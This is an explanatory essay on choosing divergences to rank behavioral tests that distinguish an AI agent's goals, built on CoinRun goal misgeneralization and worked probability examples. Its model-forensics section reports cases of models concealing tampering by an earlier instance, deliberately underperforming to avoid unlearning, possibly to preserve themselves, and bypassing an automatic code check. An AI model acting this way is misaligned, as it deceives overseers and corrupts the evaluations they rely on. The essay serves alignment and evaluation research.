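# Choosing a divergence to score behavioral tests that tell two goal hypotheses apart

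## Goal hypotheses, predicted actions and the evidence in one trial

An AI agent that learns by trial and error can perform well while pursuing a goal its developers did not intend. The developers choose what to reward, but they usually have to infer the agent's goal from its actions. A goal hypothesis is a claim about what the agent is pursuing that is precise enough to predict its actions. To compare two goal hypotheses, researchers put the agent in a situation, called a test, and record its action. Each run of the test gives one action and is called a trial.

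Some tests separate two hypotheses better than others, and because trials take time and money, it helps to rank the candidate tests before running any of them. One way is to write down the probability each hypothesis assigns to each possible action, then score the test by the divergence between the two distributions, a number that is zero when they are equal and positive when they differ. Statisticians have several divergences, including total variation, Jensen–Shannon, Kullback–Leibler, Hellinger and Chernoff information, and these can rank the same two tests differently.

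### Behavior that fits more than one goal

The standard example comes from CoinRun, a simple video game in which the player starts at the left of a level, gets past monsters and other obstacles, and collects a coin. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021; published at ICML 2022), Langosco, Koch and colleagues trained agents on levels where the coin always lay at the right end, next to a wall. Only the coin brought reward. When they then moved the coin to random places, the agents mostly ignored it and ran to the end of the level as competently as before.

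On the training levels, an agent that pursues the coin and an agent that pursues the right-hand end behave the same way, so no amount of footage from those levels could have shown which kind the researchers had. Langosco and colleagues compare this with what earlier work on inferring rewards from behavior calls experimental unidentifiability, where an agent's behavior is optimal under two reward functions that would require different behavior elsewhere. Varied training levels help because they include cases where the two goals require different behavior. Placing the coin randomly in 2% of the training levels greatly reduced the problem, and a replication in *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) found that agents trained with the coin anywhere in the last fifth of the level coped with a coin anywhere in the level.

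Moving the coin does not make every level a good test, though. Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) repeated the experiment in *CoinRun* and found that the agent got the randomly placed coin in 59.13% of 50,000 levels. A crude policy that only moved right, sometimes jumping, got the coin 55.50% of the time because the coin often lies on the way, so the agent's success rate is weak evidence that it was seeking coins. Levels where the agent had already gone past the coin were more informative. In one, the agent stayed at the right-hand wall, jumping up and down, with the coin in plain view behind it.

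A test can also rule out one goal without distinguishing between two others. An agent that runs to the end of the level may be heading right or heading for the tall wall there, and moving the coin doesn't distinguish these goals. So Langosco and colleagues built levels with an end wall that the agent could pass through. An agent drawn to the wall should stop at it or come back, while one heading right should continue past it. The agent continued in all 114 cases.

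### Changing the environment to separate explanations

Researchers now face the same problem with language models, in less controlled settings. *Model Incrimination* (ICML 2026) describes how to find out whether a worrying action reflects malign intent or something harmless such as confusion. Investigators read the model's written reasoning to collect possible explanations, then change the environment in ways that should alter the behavior if one explanation is right but not if another is. The research group behind the paper has since renamed this work "model forensics".

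In *Why Did My Model Do That?*, Singh, Kroiz and colleagues gave DeepSeek R1, a reasoning model, a short mathematics evaluation and asked it to report anything suspicious. The files included a note in which an earlier instance of R1 supposedly explained that it had made the questions too easy, so that nobody could properly assess the models for use in autonomous weapons. R1 concealed the tampering in 46.9% of runs. It might have done so out of concern about the weapons or to stay consistent with its earlier self, and either motive would explain the concealment. The researchers then changed the note's author to a whistleblowing developer. Concern about weapons predicts roughly the same rate of concealment as before, whereas consistency with an earlier self predicts a lower one. The rate fell to 7.4%. In other models, the same change reduced the rate by at most half.

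Two further checks support this reading. When the earlier instance had tampered for fun, R1 kept quiet in only 1 of 86 runs, so it could identify the note as something to report. R1 also expressed doubt about the note's truth at similar rates in both versions (12.2% and 16.6% of runs), so it is unlikely that R1 simply trusted its earlier self more than a stranger.

*How to Design Environments for Understanding Model Motives*, by the same group, describes a second case. R1 read that models scoring above 50% in arithmetic would undergo unlearning instead of deployment, and it deliberately did badly in 60.5% of runs. R1 may have been trying to preserve itself, or it may have misread the document as an instruction to score low. When the researchers reworded the material to make clear that it was not an instruction, but kept the same consequences, the rate dropped to 4.2%.

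Others vary many features of the environment at once. *Propensity Inference* (Järviniemi, Makins and colleagues, 2026) measured how 12 features, six strategic and six non-strategic, change how often language models take unsanctioned actions. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) makes the same distinction in its *Frontier AI Trends Report*. Strategic features, such as a threat to the model's continued operation, would influence behavior if certain goals were driving it. They accounted for roughly half of the changes in behavior, although AISI acknowledges that the exact line between the two kinds of feature is unsettled.

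In the R1 cases, the researchers predicted only whether the rate should fall or stay the same. That is enough to interpret a drop from 46.9% to 7.4%, but not to decide beforehand which of several possible changes would best separate the explanations. That decision requires a probability for every action under each explanation.

### From a goal to a probability for each action

Predicting these probabilities from a goal hypothesis, such as "the agent is after the coin", also requires a model of how the agent chooses actions, one that covers how reliably it does what serves the goal, what it can perceive and how often it makes mistakes. Together, the hypothesis and the model give a predicted action distribution. Let p be the distribution under the coin goal and q the distribution under the right-end goal.

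One popular choice model makes an action's probability rise exponentially with its value. Langosco and colleagues cite a version that gives each whole course of play a probability proportional to exp(R), where R is the reward it would earn under the hypothesized goal. For a choice between two paths, the odds of taking the upper one equal exp(d), where d is how much more the upper path is worth. If d is 0.847, the odds are 7 to 3 and the agent goes up with probability 0.7. Doubling all the values leaves the goal unchanged but raises that probability to 0.845. The goal doesn't determine the scale of the values, which sets how strongly the agent favors better actions, so the tester has to estimate it, for instance from the agent's behavior on unrelated tasks.

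The alternative is simulation, which means training agents on the hypothesized reward, running them in the test and counting what they do. Langosco and colleagues mention this option but call it intractable for computing the probability of an entire course of play. It is much more manageable when there are only two or three possible actions to count. Armstrong and colleagues report figures that can serve as a pair of predictions. The standard agent got the coin in 59.13% of levels, and an agent they trained toward the coin with their own method got it in 71.70%. If these agents stand in for the right-end goal and the coin goal, then in a level with a randomly placed coin, "gets the coin" has probability 0.591 under the right-end goal and 0.717 under the coin goal. The test is weak because these predictions are so close.

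Counting is also a way to estimate the action probabilities of the agent under study. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) had a language model navigate small grid mazes repeatedly and counted how often it made each move. The probabilities the model assigned to its next word were useless for this because they went to 1 once it had finished reasoning. One grid had two equally short routes to the target, with a key on one of them that opened nothing. An agent interested only in the target should take each route about half the time, but this one collected the key 67.3% of the time.

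Arghal and colleagues also warn that an agent may fail to reach something because it lacks the ability, and a tester who forgets this will conclude that it lacks the goal. Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, deny that goal-directedness can be measured objectively; in their view it only indicates how well a formal model fits the system. Even if one rejects that view, an observation that seems to count against a goal may only count against the choice model used to predict actions from that goal.

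### FORK and TURN-BACK

Two invented tests, set in a game like CoinRun, illustrate how the scores compare. In FORK, the path splits and the coin lies on the upper branch. The agent takes that branch with probability 0.7 if its goal is the coin and 0.3 if its goal is the right end.

In TURN-BACK the agent has already run past the coin and stands at the right-hand end with the coin behind it, much like the agent that kept jumping at the wall. Under the coin goal it turns back with probability 0.2. This probability is low because the agent often fails to notice the coin. If it notices the coin in one run out of five and then nearly always goes back, the probability is about 0.2. Under the right-end goal the agent has no reason to go back, and the probability is 0.000001. Counting turns in simulated runs would not give this figure, since 10,000 runs would almost certainly contain none. It has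 to come from a choice model, and an error in it could matter a great deal.

| Test | Action | p (coin goal) | q (right-end goal) | p/q | ln(p/q) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FORK | upper path | 0.7 | 0.3 | 2.33 | 0.85 |
| FORK | lower path | 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.43 | −0.85 |
| TURN-BACK | turns back | 0.2 | 0.000001 | 200,000 | 12.21 |
| TURN-BACK | stays | 0.8 | 0.999999 | 0.80 | −0.22 |

### Updating on one trial

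The fifth column gives the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the action under the coin goal divided by its probability under the right-end goal. It measures the evidence from one trial. The prior is the probability the tester gives a goal hypothesis before the test. By Bayes' rule, the odds after the trial equal the odds before it multiplied by the likelihood ratio.

Suppose a tester who knows the CoinRun results gives the coin goal a prior of 0.2, or odds of 1 to 4. The tester runs FORK once and the agent takes the upper path. Multiplying the odds by 7/3 gives 7 to 12, so the probability of the coin goal rises to 7/19, or about 0.37. If the agent takes the upper path again in a second, independent trial, the odds become 49 to 36 and the probability about 0.58.

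Multiplying ratios over many trials is awkward, so statisticians add their natural logarithms instead. The sum is the log-likelihood ratio. In FORK each trial adds or subtracts 0.85, so one upper path and one lower path cancel exactly. In TURN-BACK a single turn back adds 12.21, which raises our doubtful tester's probability from 0.2 to 0.99998. A trial in which the agent stays subtracts only 0.22, so it would take 55 such trials to offset one turn back.

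*If we had a misalignment warning shot*, a later post by the group, describes a test of this kind from model forensics. Kimi K2 Thinking, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, sometimes got around an automatic code check instead of fixing the errors it flagged. To see whether the model knew it was doing wrong, the investigators let it choose the scope of a review, expecting that a model with something to hide would prefer a narrow one. The model showed no such preference after cheating. The investigators read little into this, because a misaligned model might also have shown no preference if it suspected a test or was unwilling to cover anything up. When an action is improbable even under the misalignment hypothesis, its absence has a likelihood ratio close to 1 and so provides little evidence.

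If p and q are equal, every likelihood ratio is 1 and its logarithm is 0, so no number of trials changes the odds. Every divergence between p and q is also zero. The CoinRun training levels come close to this condition. Rajcic and Søgaard give a purer example, a mouse in a maze with no cheese. Searching for cheese and wandering at random are then indistinguishable, however long anyone watches.

A tester who has to name one goal at the end also cares how often the answer will be wrong. The Bayes error is the lowest achievable probability of naming the wrong goal, averaged over the prior. The tester achieves it by naming whichever goal is more probable after the agent's action. To find how much each action adds to the error, the tester multiplies each goal's prior by the probability it gives that action and takes the smaller product. With a prior of 0.5 on each goal, the upper and lower paths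 in one trial of FORK each add 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.15, for a Bayes error of 0.3. Guessing without a test would give an error of 0.5.

With the doubtful tester's prior of 0.2, the upper path contributes 0.2 × 0.7 = 0.14 to the probability of error and the lower path contributes 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.06. The total is 0.2, the same as for someone who names the right-end goal without running the trial. The trial moves the tester's belief from 0.2 to 0.37 after the upper path or 0.10 after the lower path, but both are below one half, so the tester names the right-end goal either way.

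It is not obvious which test is better. FORK provides a modest amount of evidence on every trial, whatever the agent does. TURN-BACK provides almost none on most trials, even when the agent is after the coin, but occasionally a trial provides nearly conclusive evidence.

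## Total variation and Jensen–Shannon: what a single trial is worth

The choice between FORK and TURN-BACK for a single trial depends on what the trial is for. A tester who must name a goal right afterwards wants the lowest chance of error, which total variation gives directly when the two goals are equally likely beforehand. A tester who will go on testing may care more about how much uncertainty the trial is expected to remove, which the Jensen–Shannon divergence measures. With equal priors, FORK is better on both criteria, though only slightly on uncertainty, but TURN-BACK is better on both when the prior on the coin goal is 0.05.

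### Total variation and the chance of a wrong answer

Total variation adds up the absolute differences between the two predicted probabilities and halves the sum:

TV = ½ Σ |p(a) − q(a)|

In FORK the predictions differ by 0.4 on each path, so TV is 0.4. In TURN-BACK they differ by just under 0.2 on each action, so TV is about 0.2. *Total Variation Distance between Product Distributions* (Avital, Kontorovich and colleagues, 2026) equivalently defines TV as the largest difference between the probabilities that the two predictions assign to any set of actions. TV reaches 1 when the predictions have no action in common.

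With a prior of 0.5 on each goal, action a adds ½ min(p(a), q(a)) to the Bayes error. The smaller of two numbers is half their sum minus half the difference between them, and p and q each sum to 1, so

Bayes error = ½ Σ min(p(a), q(a)) = ½ (1 − TV)

After one trial, the error is 0.30 for FORK and 0.40 for TURN-BACK. The two predictions taken from Armstrong and colleagues' CoinRun agents give a TV of 0.126 and an error of 0.44, not much better than guessing.

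Because of this link to errors, some researchers define success by total variation. Kazemi and Jog (2026), in *Tight Information Complexity of the Coin Problem in the Broadcast Model*, study observers who each see one toss of a biased coin and pool what they know. They count a scheme as successful once the total variation between the pooled messages under the two hypotheses reaches a fixed level, such as 1/3. By that standard, one trial is enough for FORK but not for TURN-BACK.

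### When one goal starts out more likely

The formula ½(1 − TV) holds only for equal priors. If the coin goal has prior π, each predicted probability has to be multiplied by its goal's prior first:

Bayes error = Σ min(π p(a), (1 − π) q(a)) = ½ (1 − Σ |π p(a) − (1 − π) q(a)|)

Suppose π is 0.05. Without a test, the tester names the right-end goal and is wrong 5% of the time. FORK can't change this verdict, just as it couldn't with the doubtful tester's prior of 0.2. Even seeing the upper path raises the probability of the coin goal only to 0.11, so the overall error rate stays at 5%.

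In TURN-BACK, the prior times the predicted probability of turning back is 0.01 for the coin goal and about 0.000001 for the right-end goal. If the agent turns back, the tester switches to the coin goal and is almost certainly right. If it doesn't turn back, the tester keeps to the right-end goal, and the probability of this outcome with the coin goal being true is 0.05 × 0.8 = 0.04. The trial therefore reduces the tester's error from 0.05 to 0.04.

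To overturn odds of 19 to 1, an action needs a likelihood ratio above 19. The highest ratio is 2.33 in FORK and 200,000 in TURN-BACK. Let π be the prior probability of the coin goal. One trial of FORK can change the verdict only if π is between 0.3 and 0.7, and its error is 0.30 throughout that range. TURN-BACK has an error of 0.8π for π up to about 0.56. TURN-BACK is therefore the better test when π is below 0.375, and FORK is better when π is between 0.375 and 0.7. Above 0.7, neither test can change the verdict.

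Pensia, Jog and Loh (2024), in *The Sample Complexity of Simple Binary Hypothesis Testing*, note that the measure that replaces total variation under unequal priors can be zero for two distributions that differ. This happens with FORK at a prior of 0.05. A tester who ranks tests by plain TV would still prefer FORK, because its TV is 0.4 and the other test's is 0.2.

Penalizing errors more heavily when one goal is true has the same effect as raising that goal's prior. The identity in *Generalized Bhattacharyya and Chernoff upper bounds on Bayes error using quasi-arithmetic means* (2014) multiplies each goal's prior by the penalty for errors made when that goal is true. If the penalty for overlooking a coin-seeker is 19 times the penalty for a false alarm, a coin goal with a prior of 0.05 carries as much weight as a right-end goal with a prior of 0.95. Plain TV then ranks the tests correctly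 again, with FORK first.

### Jensen–Shannon divergence

The Jensen–Shannon divergence compares each prediction with a mixture of the two. With equal priors the mixture is m(a) = ½ p(a) + ½ q(a), the probability that an undecided tester would give to each action. The divergence is

JS = ½ Σ p(a) ln(p(a)/m(a)) + ½ Σ q(a) ln(q(a)/m(a))

Each of the two sums is a Kullback–Leibler divergence from one goal's prediction to the mixture. In FORK the mixture gives each path 0.5, and both sums equal 0.7 ln 1.4 + 0.3 ln 0.6 = 0.0823. In TURN-BACK the mixture gives 0.1 to turning back and 0.9 to staying, so the sum is 0.0444 for the coin goal and 0.1053 for the right-end goal, and their average is 0.0749. These figures use natural logarithms, so they are in nats. One bit is ln 2, or 0.693 nats.

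For unequal priors, the weights π and 1 − π replace the two halves in both the mixture and the average. Richter, Ben-Ari and colleagues (2026) give this general form in *Sample complexity bounds for the Jensen-Shannon divergence* and note that most users set the weight to one half.

The weighted version has a direct meaning for a tester. Statisticians measure uncertainty by entropy, the sum of −P ln P over the possibilities. For two goals it is 0.693 when they are equally likely, 0.611 when the odds are 7 to 3 and 0 when one of them is certain. The expected drop in entropy from a trial is the mutual information between the goal and the action, which researchers who plan experiments usually call the expected information gain. Written out, it averages ln(P(goal | a)/P(goal)) over all pairs of goal and action. By Bayes' rule, P(goal | a)/P(goal) equals P(a | goal)/m(a). The average is then

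π Σ p(a) ln(p(a)/m(a)) + (1 − π) Σ q(a) ln(q(a)/m(a))

and this is the weighted Jensen–Shannon divergence.

The two invented tests confirm it. With equal priors, FORK always raises the tester's probability for one goal to 0.7, whichever path the agent takes, so entropy falls from 0.693 to 0.611, a drop of 0.082. In TURN-BACK, the agent turns back in one run out of ten, which leaves almost no uncertainty. In the other nine it stays, which lowers the probability of the coin goal only from 0.5 to 0.44 and leaves an entropy of 0.687. Average entropy over all runs is 0.618, a drop of 0.075.

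The drop in uncertainty cannot exceed the initial uncertainty, so for two goals the divergence never exceeds ln 2 nats, or one bit. A lopsided prior lowers the limit further, to 0.199 nats at a prior of 0.05. *Comparing cosmic web classifiers using information theory* (2016), from astronomy, also derives the one-bit limit from the mutual information between an observation and the label of the distribution it came from. The forum post *You Are Not Measuring What You Think You Are Measuring* uses this limit to argue against "one-bit experiments", such as asking whether a network trained to reach a coin still goes to it after the coin has moved. If the tester considers only two goals, recording more detail about the agent's run can bring a test closer to one bit but never past it. FORK reaches 12% of one bit and TURN-BACK 11%.

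| Prior of the coin goal | Error with no trial | Error after FORK | Error after TURN-BACK | Information from FORK (nats) | Information from TURN-BACK (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.40 | 0.0823 | 0.0749 |
| 0.2 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.16 | 0.0532 | 0.0679 |
| 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.04 | 0.0160 | 0.0310 |

In the bottom row, FORK can't change the verdict, but it still provides some information that would be useful in a later trial. At this prior, TURN-BACK provides about twice as much. The ranking by information changes at a prior of about 0.39, close to the 0.375 at which the ranking by error changes.

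### How far apart the two scores can be

With equal priors, total variation (TV) and the Jensen–Shannon divergence bound each other. Richter and colleagues quote a known result that the error after one trial is at most ½(1 − d), where d is the Jensen–Shannon divergence in bits. Since the error equals ½(1 − TV), d can't exceed TV. In the other direction, Pinsker's inequality for Kullback–Leibler divergences implies that the Jensen–Shannon divergence in nats is at least TV²/2.

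For FORK these limits are 0.08 and 0.277 nats, and its score of 0.0823 is just above the lower one. For TURN-BACK they are 0.02 and 0.139 nats, and its score of 0.0749 is near the middle of the range. For a given TV, information is lowest when every action provides the same modest evidence, and higher when some actions nearly settle which hypothesis is true.

The two scores can therefore disagree even with equal priors. In a weaker fork, for example, the agent might go up with probability 0.61 under the coin goal and 0.39 under the right-end goal. Its TV is 0.22, slightly more than TURN-BACK's, so a tester who must answer after one trial should prefer it. But it provides only 0.024 nats, a third of what TURN-BACK does. *What are the Differences between Bayesian Classifiers and Mutual-Information Classifiers?* (2011) describes the general case, in which mutual information and accuracy have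 no one-to-one relation.

Information can be turned into a range for the error, but the range is wide. *Learning to Bound the Multi-class Bayes Error* (2018) gives upper and lower bounds based on the prior-weighted Jensen–Shannon divergence and criticizes them as loose. These bounds put the error between 0.19 and 0.44 for FORK and between 0.20 and 0.45 for TURN-BACK. The true errors are 0.30 and 0.40, but the ranges are too similar to show which test has the lower error. A tester who wants the one-trial error should compute it directly, which takes no more work than computing the divergence.

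### Choosing environments by expected information

In 1956, Dennis Lindley proposed valuing an experiment by the information it is expected to provide, and the idea is now standard wherever experiments are expensive. *ProbeAudit* (2026), a study of how AI systems choose scientific experiments, compares its own method of choosing between rival explanations with the mutual information between hypothesis and outcome. The closest parallel to goal tests comes from inverse reinforcement learning, where a learner infers an unknown reward by watching an expert pursue it. In the active version, the learner also chooses the situations in which the expert acts.

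Bajgar, Gould and colleagues (2024), in *Toward Information Theoretic Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, let the learner choose the square of a small grid from which the expert starts. The learner holds a probability distribution over possible rewards and assumes that the expert favors better actions exponentially more. To estimate the information from a starting square, the program

1. draws a set of possible rewards from the learner's current beliefs;
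2. simulates a few courses of play for each reward;
3. takes the logarithm of each course's probability under its own reward and subtracts the logarithm of its average probability under all the sampled rewards;
4. averages the differences.

With only two candidate rewards, this procedure estimates the weighted Jensen–Shannon divergence, because the average in step 3 is the mixture m. In the experiments, the program drew 20 rewards and simulated two courses for each. For two goals and two actions, the exact sum has four terms, so a tester doesn't need to sample.

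The first test environment was a 6 × 6 grid with a goal square worth 100 points, a penalty of 1 for ordinary squares, and unknown penalties of up to 100 for water, mud and lava. One corner was a jail that the expert could not leave. The second was a 7 × 7 grid in which every square had its own random reward. In both, choosing starting squares by how informative they would be left less uncertainty about the reward than choosing them at random, and the policies trained on the inferred rewards performed better. Concentrating the simulations on promising squares gave the same quality as plain sampling with about half as many simulations.

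The researchers also compared whole courses of play with single actions. The learner learned more from a whole course than from one action, but it learned more still from the same number of actions, each requested in a separately chosen square. The better choice depends on how much effort it takes to set up a new situation compared with letting the current one run. Goal testers face the same choice between recording one action per trial and following the agent for longer.

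Kweon and colleagues (2023) proposed starting the expert wherever its actions would be hardest to predict. *PAC Apprenticeship Learning with Bayesian Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Bajgar, Gould and colleagues, 2025) shows how the jail square can stop this method from learning anything. No action in the jail makes any difference, so an expert there acts at random whatever the reward is. Because its actions are as unpredictable as possible, the method starts it there every time, and the learner finds out nothing about the reward. The paper's two information-based methods reached an optimal policy within 10 steps in all 16 runs. On a grid with random rewards, the older method progressed at first but stalled after about 50 steps because it kept returning to squares where several actions were about equally good.

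The reason is that the Jensen–Shannon divergence is the entropy of the mixture minus the average entropy of the two predictions, while the older method uses only the entropy of the mixture. In a level of the coin game where the agent must go through one of two identical doors, both goals predict a probability of 0.5 for each door.

| Test | Entropy of the mixture | Average entropy when the goal is known | Difference (JS) |
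|---|---|---|---|
| Two identical doors | 0.693 | 0.693 | 0 |
| FORK | 0.693 | 0.611 | 0.082 |
| TURN-BACK | 0.325 | 0.250 | 0.075 |

Ranked by unpredictability, the doors tie with FORK and beat TURN-BACK, though no number of trials with them could say anything about the goal.

A different entropy-based method, from Lopes and colleagues in 2009, measures uncertainty about the expert's action probabilities. Bajgar and colleagues give an example with two states. In the first, the learner knows which action is best but not whether it is worth 5 or 7 points, against 1 for the alternative. In the second, the learner doesn't know which action is best. The method scores the first state at 1.0 and the second at 0.86, so it selects the first for a demonstration, even though the learner already knows what to do there. The first state is also the worse choice for learning the reward from one action,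 because the expert picks the better action more than 99.9% of the time whether it is worth 5 or 7. Observing one action there yields about 0.0001 nats about the reward, compared with about 0.06 in the second state. Uncertainty about the expert's action probabilities is useful only if an observed action could help show which probabilities are right.

Bajgar and colleagues also separate learning a reward from learning to act well, since a learner may know enough to choose the best action everywhere and still be unsure of the reward values. One of their methods targets information about the reward, and the other targets information about where the learner's current policy makes serious mistakes. On a 10 × 10 grid with only two possible starting squares, a version of the second method that gives more weight to frequently visited squares had eliminated all losses by step 50, ahead of the alternatives.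 On an 8 × 8 grid where the agent could start anywhere, both methods did about as well as an older method that requests demonstrations where the current policy might do worst. A tester who wants to tell two goals apart is trying to learn the reward.

The proof of the second method's guarantee relies on total variation (TV). If the current policy might be badly wrong in some state, the hypotheses "right" and "wrong" must predict noticeably different actions there. The proof puts a lower limit on the TV between those predictions, then uses Pinsker's inequality to turn it into a minimum amount of information per demonstration. The guarantee is very loose. With 100 squares, five actions and a tolerated failure probability of 0.1, it allows for more than ten billion demonstrations, whereas the weighted version of the method met the same standard in about 50.

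Villin, Freihaut and colleagues (2026), in *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, let the learner change the rules of the environment, as when a robotics lab varies the friction or mass of an object. Under one set of rules, the learner cannot tell some rewards apart however many expert demonstrations it collects, much as the CoinRun training levels could not separate the coin from the right-hand end. Earlier work had shown that two sufficiently different environments can resolve the ambiguity, and Villin and colleagues ask which ones to choose. They measure how informative an environment is by how strongly the expert's behavior there would respond to a small change in the reward, compared with what earlier demonstrations have already established. Choosing environments this way took as few as a fifth as many demonstrations as the alternatives to learn a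 reward that transferred equally well.

Their method begins by trying each available environment in turn, because the information in an environment depends on the reward the learner is trying to find, and a poor first estimate of that reward can lead it to choose the wrong environment. The Jensen–Shannon score of a goal test has a similar weakness, since it is only as good as the predicted probabilities p and q and the prior.

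### Does more information mean more correct answers?

Dubey, Rubavicius and colleagues (2026), in *Identifying Informative Environments for Cognition Parameter Inference via Bayesian Experimental Design*, checked whether the environment with the most expected information also gives the most accurate answers. They simulated players who click on the nodes of a tree to reveal hidden rewards, losing 1 point per click, and then choose a path through it. The players planned one, two or three moves ahead, and the researchers tried to recover this number from the clicks in trees with two to six levels.

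All the players behaved alike in a two-level tree, so it was useless, and the researchers' procedure found the right number one time in three. Expected information rose with every added level and was highest for the six-level tree. But in a comparison based on exact inference, the five-level tree led to the right answer every time and the six-level tree two times out of three. When the researchers also had to infer how many revealed values a player could remember, four levels gave the most accurate answers and five levels gave the most information. Dubey and colleagues conclude that maximizing information and maximizing accuracy are different objectives.

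This evidence is weaker than it looks. Every accuracy in that comparison is a multiple of one third, or of one sixth in the version with memory. That suggests one simulated set of games for each kind of player, which is too few to rank trees of similar quality. In the larger simulation used to estimate the information, the same tree has both the highest information and the highest accuracy. When only planning is unknown, it is the six-level tree, with 72.0% accuracy against 69.3% for five levels. When memory is unknown too, it is the five-level tree, with 88.3% against 80.0% for four levels.

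In another of their examples, the two-level tree, the procedure perfectly identified one kind of player, the kind that plans one move ahead and remembers two values. But its accuracy over all six kinds of player was 16.7%, or one in six, so it evidently gave the same answer every time. It was right about that player in the same way that the doubtful tester is right about right-end agents after FORK. This is a simpler explanation than the researchers', who take the result as a sign that small environments can reveal simple strategies.

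Information and accuracy can still rank two tests differently, as they do for TURN-BACK and the fork with probabilities of 0.61 and 0.39. The study's results on effort are more reliable. Larger trees require more clicks, and the three-level tree gave the most information per click for four of the six kinds of player. If one test takes much more effort per trial than another, a tester should divide each score by the effort per trial before comparing them.

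### Why the scores do not add up over trials

Running a test twice does not double its total variation. Suppose both goals are equally likely and a tester runs FORK twice. Two upper paths favor the coin goal and two lower paths favor the right-end goal, but one of each favors neither, so the tester has to guess. The error after two trials is 0.30, the same as after one, so TV remains at 0.4. In TURN-BACK the tester errs only if the agent has the coin goal and stays both times, which happens with probability 0.5 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.32, so TV rises from 0.2 to 0.36.

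A test that is worthless when run once may still be worth running several times. At a prior of 0.05 for the coin goal, one, two or three trials of FORK don't reduce the error, because even three upper paths in a row can't overturn odds of 19 to 1. Four in a row can, because they multiply the odds by almost 30, so four trials reduce the error from 0.05 to 0.046.

*On the tensorization of the variational distance* (Kontorovich, 2024) proves that the total variation over several trials is at most the sum of the single-trial values and at least, up to a constant factor, the square root of the sum of their squares. For n runs of the same test, these bounds differ by a factor of about √n. The paper also shows that no estimate based on single-trial TV alone can do better in general.

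Two tests with the same TV on a single trial can differ greatly after repeated trials. Suppose that in one test the agent goes up with probability 0.505 under one goal and 0.495 under the other. In a second test, it performs some action with probability 0.01 under one goal and never under the other. Both tests have a single-trial TV of 0.01. After 100 trials, the first has a TV of about 0.08 and an error of 0.46, while the second has a TV of 0.63 and an error of 0.18. The second does better because an agent with the first goal will probably perform the action at least once, which rules out the other goal.

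Avital and colleagues fill the gap, again up to a constant factor, with a formula that uses the whole distribution of evidence in a trial, not just its average size. Weak evidence accumulates like √n, because results in opposite directions partly cancel, while strong evidence accumulates like n until the agent has probably produced some. By this formula, FORK's total variation grows like √n from the start, and TURN-BACK's grows almost in proportion to n for the first two or three trials. For a series of different tests, computing the total variation exactly is intractable in general, even when each test has only two actions, but good approximations exist.

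The Jensen–Shannon divergence behaves more smoothly, but it isn't additive across trials either. Two trials of FORK provide 0.152 nats together, less than twice 0.0823, and two trials of TURN-BACK provide 0.145, less than twice 0.0749, because the second trial partly repeats what the tester learned from the first. The divergence also cannot exceed ln 2 (about 0.693 nats), the tester's initial uncertainty, whereas nine trials of FORK at 0.0823 nats each would total 0.74. FORK loses more to the overlap between trials than TURN-BACK does, so its lead shrinks from 0.0074 nats after one trial to 0.0070 after two.

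The number of trials needed also depends on how the tester combines them. Richter and colleagues show that, for a fixed target error, a number proportional to 1/JS is enough if the tester adds up the log-likelihood ratios. If the tester instead reaches a verdict after each trial and takes a majority vote, their figure is proportional to 1/JS². Their proof for the majority vote applies when a single verdict is equally likely to be wrong under either goal, which is true of FORK but not of TURN-BACK. An agent that wants the coin stays put in 80% of TURN-BACK trials, and each of those trials produces a verdict for the right-end goal. With more trials, the majority becomes more likely to be wrong about such an agent, and the error approaches 0.5. A tester who adds up the log-likelihood ratios needs only one turn back to get the right answer.

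The best test for one trial is therefore not always the best one to repeat, and with enough repetitions TURN-BACK overtakes FORK. The log-likelihood ratio does add up over independent trials, so its average under either goal does too.

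## Kullback–Leibler divergence and its two directions

The average log-likelihood ratio per trial depends on which goal the agent has, because the goal determines how often each action occurs. If the agent is after the coin, its actions follow p, and the average evidence for the coin goal is

KL(p‖q) = Σ p(a) ln(p(a)/q(a))

If the agent is after the right-hand end, its actions follow q, and the average evidence for the right-end goal is

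KL(q‖p) = Σ q(a) ln(q(a)/p(a))

These are the two directions of the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. Blahut, in *Hypothesis Testing and Information Theory*, credits Solomon Kullback with the concept and defines it the same way, as the mean log-likelihood ratio for one hypothesis against another.

### Opposite rankings of FORK and TURN-BACK

In FORK, a coin-seeker takes the upper path in 70% of trials and the lower path in 30%. Each upper-path trial gives 0.847 nats of evidence for the coin goal, and each lower-path trial gives 0.847 nats against it. The average, KL(p‖q), is therefore (0.7 − 0.3) × 0.847 = 0.339 nats. Swapping the goals only swaps the probabilities of the two paths, so KL(q‖p) is also 0.339 nats.

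On the TURN-BACK test, the KL divergence depends on which hypothesis is true. A coin-seeker turns back in 20% of trials, each adding 12.21 nats of evidence for the coin goal, and stays in the other 80%, each subtracting 0.223, for an average of 2.26 nats per trial. An agent heading for the right-hand end stays in all but one trial in a million. Each stay adds 0.223 nats of evidence for the right-end goal, so the average is also 0.223.

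| Test | KL(p‖q), coin goal true | KL(q‖p), right-end goal true |
|---|---|---|
| FORK | 0.339 | 0.339 |
| TURN-BACK | 2.26 | 0.223 |

By KL(p‖q), TURN-BACK is almost seven times as good as FORK. By KL(q‖p), FORK is one and a half times as good as TURN-BACK.

The choice of direction matters less when no action is nearly impossible under either goal. The predictions from Armstrong and colleagues' two CoinRun agents give a divergence of 0.034 in one direction and 0.036 in the other. A tester would need about ten such levels to collect as much evidence as one trial of FORK.

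### Adding up over trials and steps

KL divergence adds up exactly over independent trials, unlike total variation and the Jensen–Shannon divergence, so n trials of a test have n times the KL divergence of one. Ranking tests by KL divergence therefore gives the same order whether each test is run once or a thousand times.

Blahut extends the sum to series that mix several kinds of measurement. Ten trials of FORK and ten of TURN-BACK have a KL(p‖q) of 3.4 + 22.6 = 26.0 and a KL(q‖p) of 3.4 + 2.2 = 5.6. A mixture scores between the two unmixed plans of the same length. If all tests cost the same per trial, a tester who has chosen one direction gets the highest total by using every trial for the test that scores highest in that direction.

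The sum is valid only if the trials are independent given the goal. In TURN-BACK, a coin-seeker must have an independent chance of noticing the coin in every run. If the agent overlooks the coin because of a level's layout, rerunning that level will produce the same result, and the sum will overstate the evidence.

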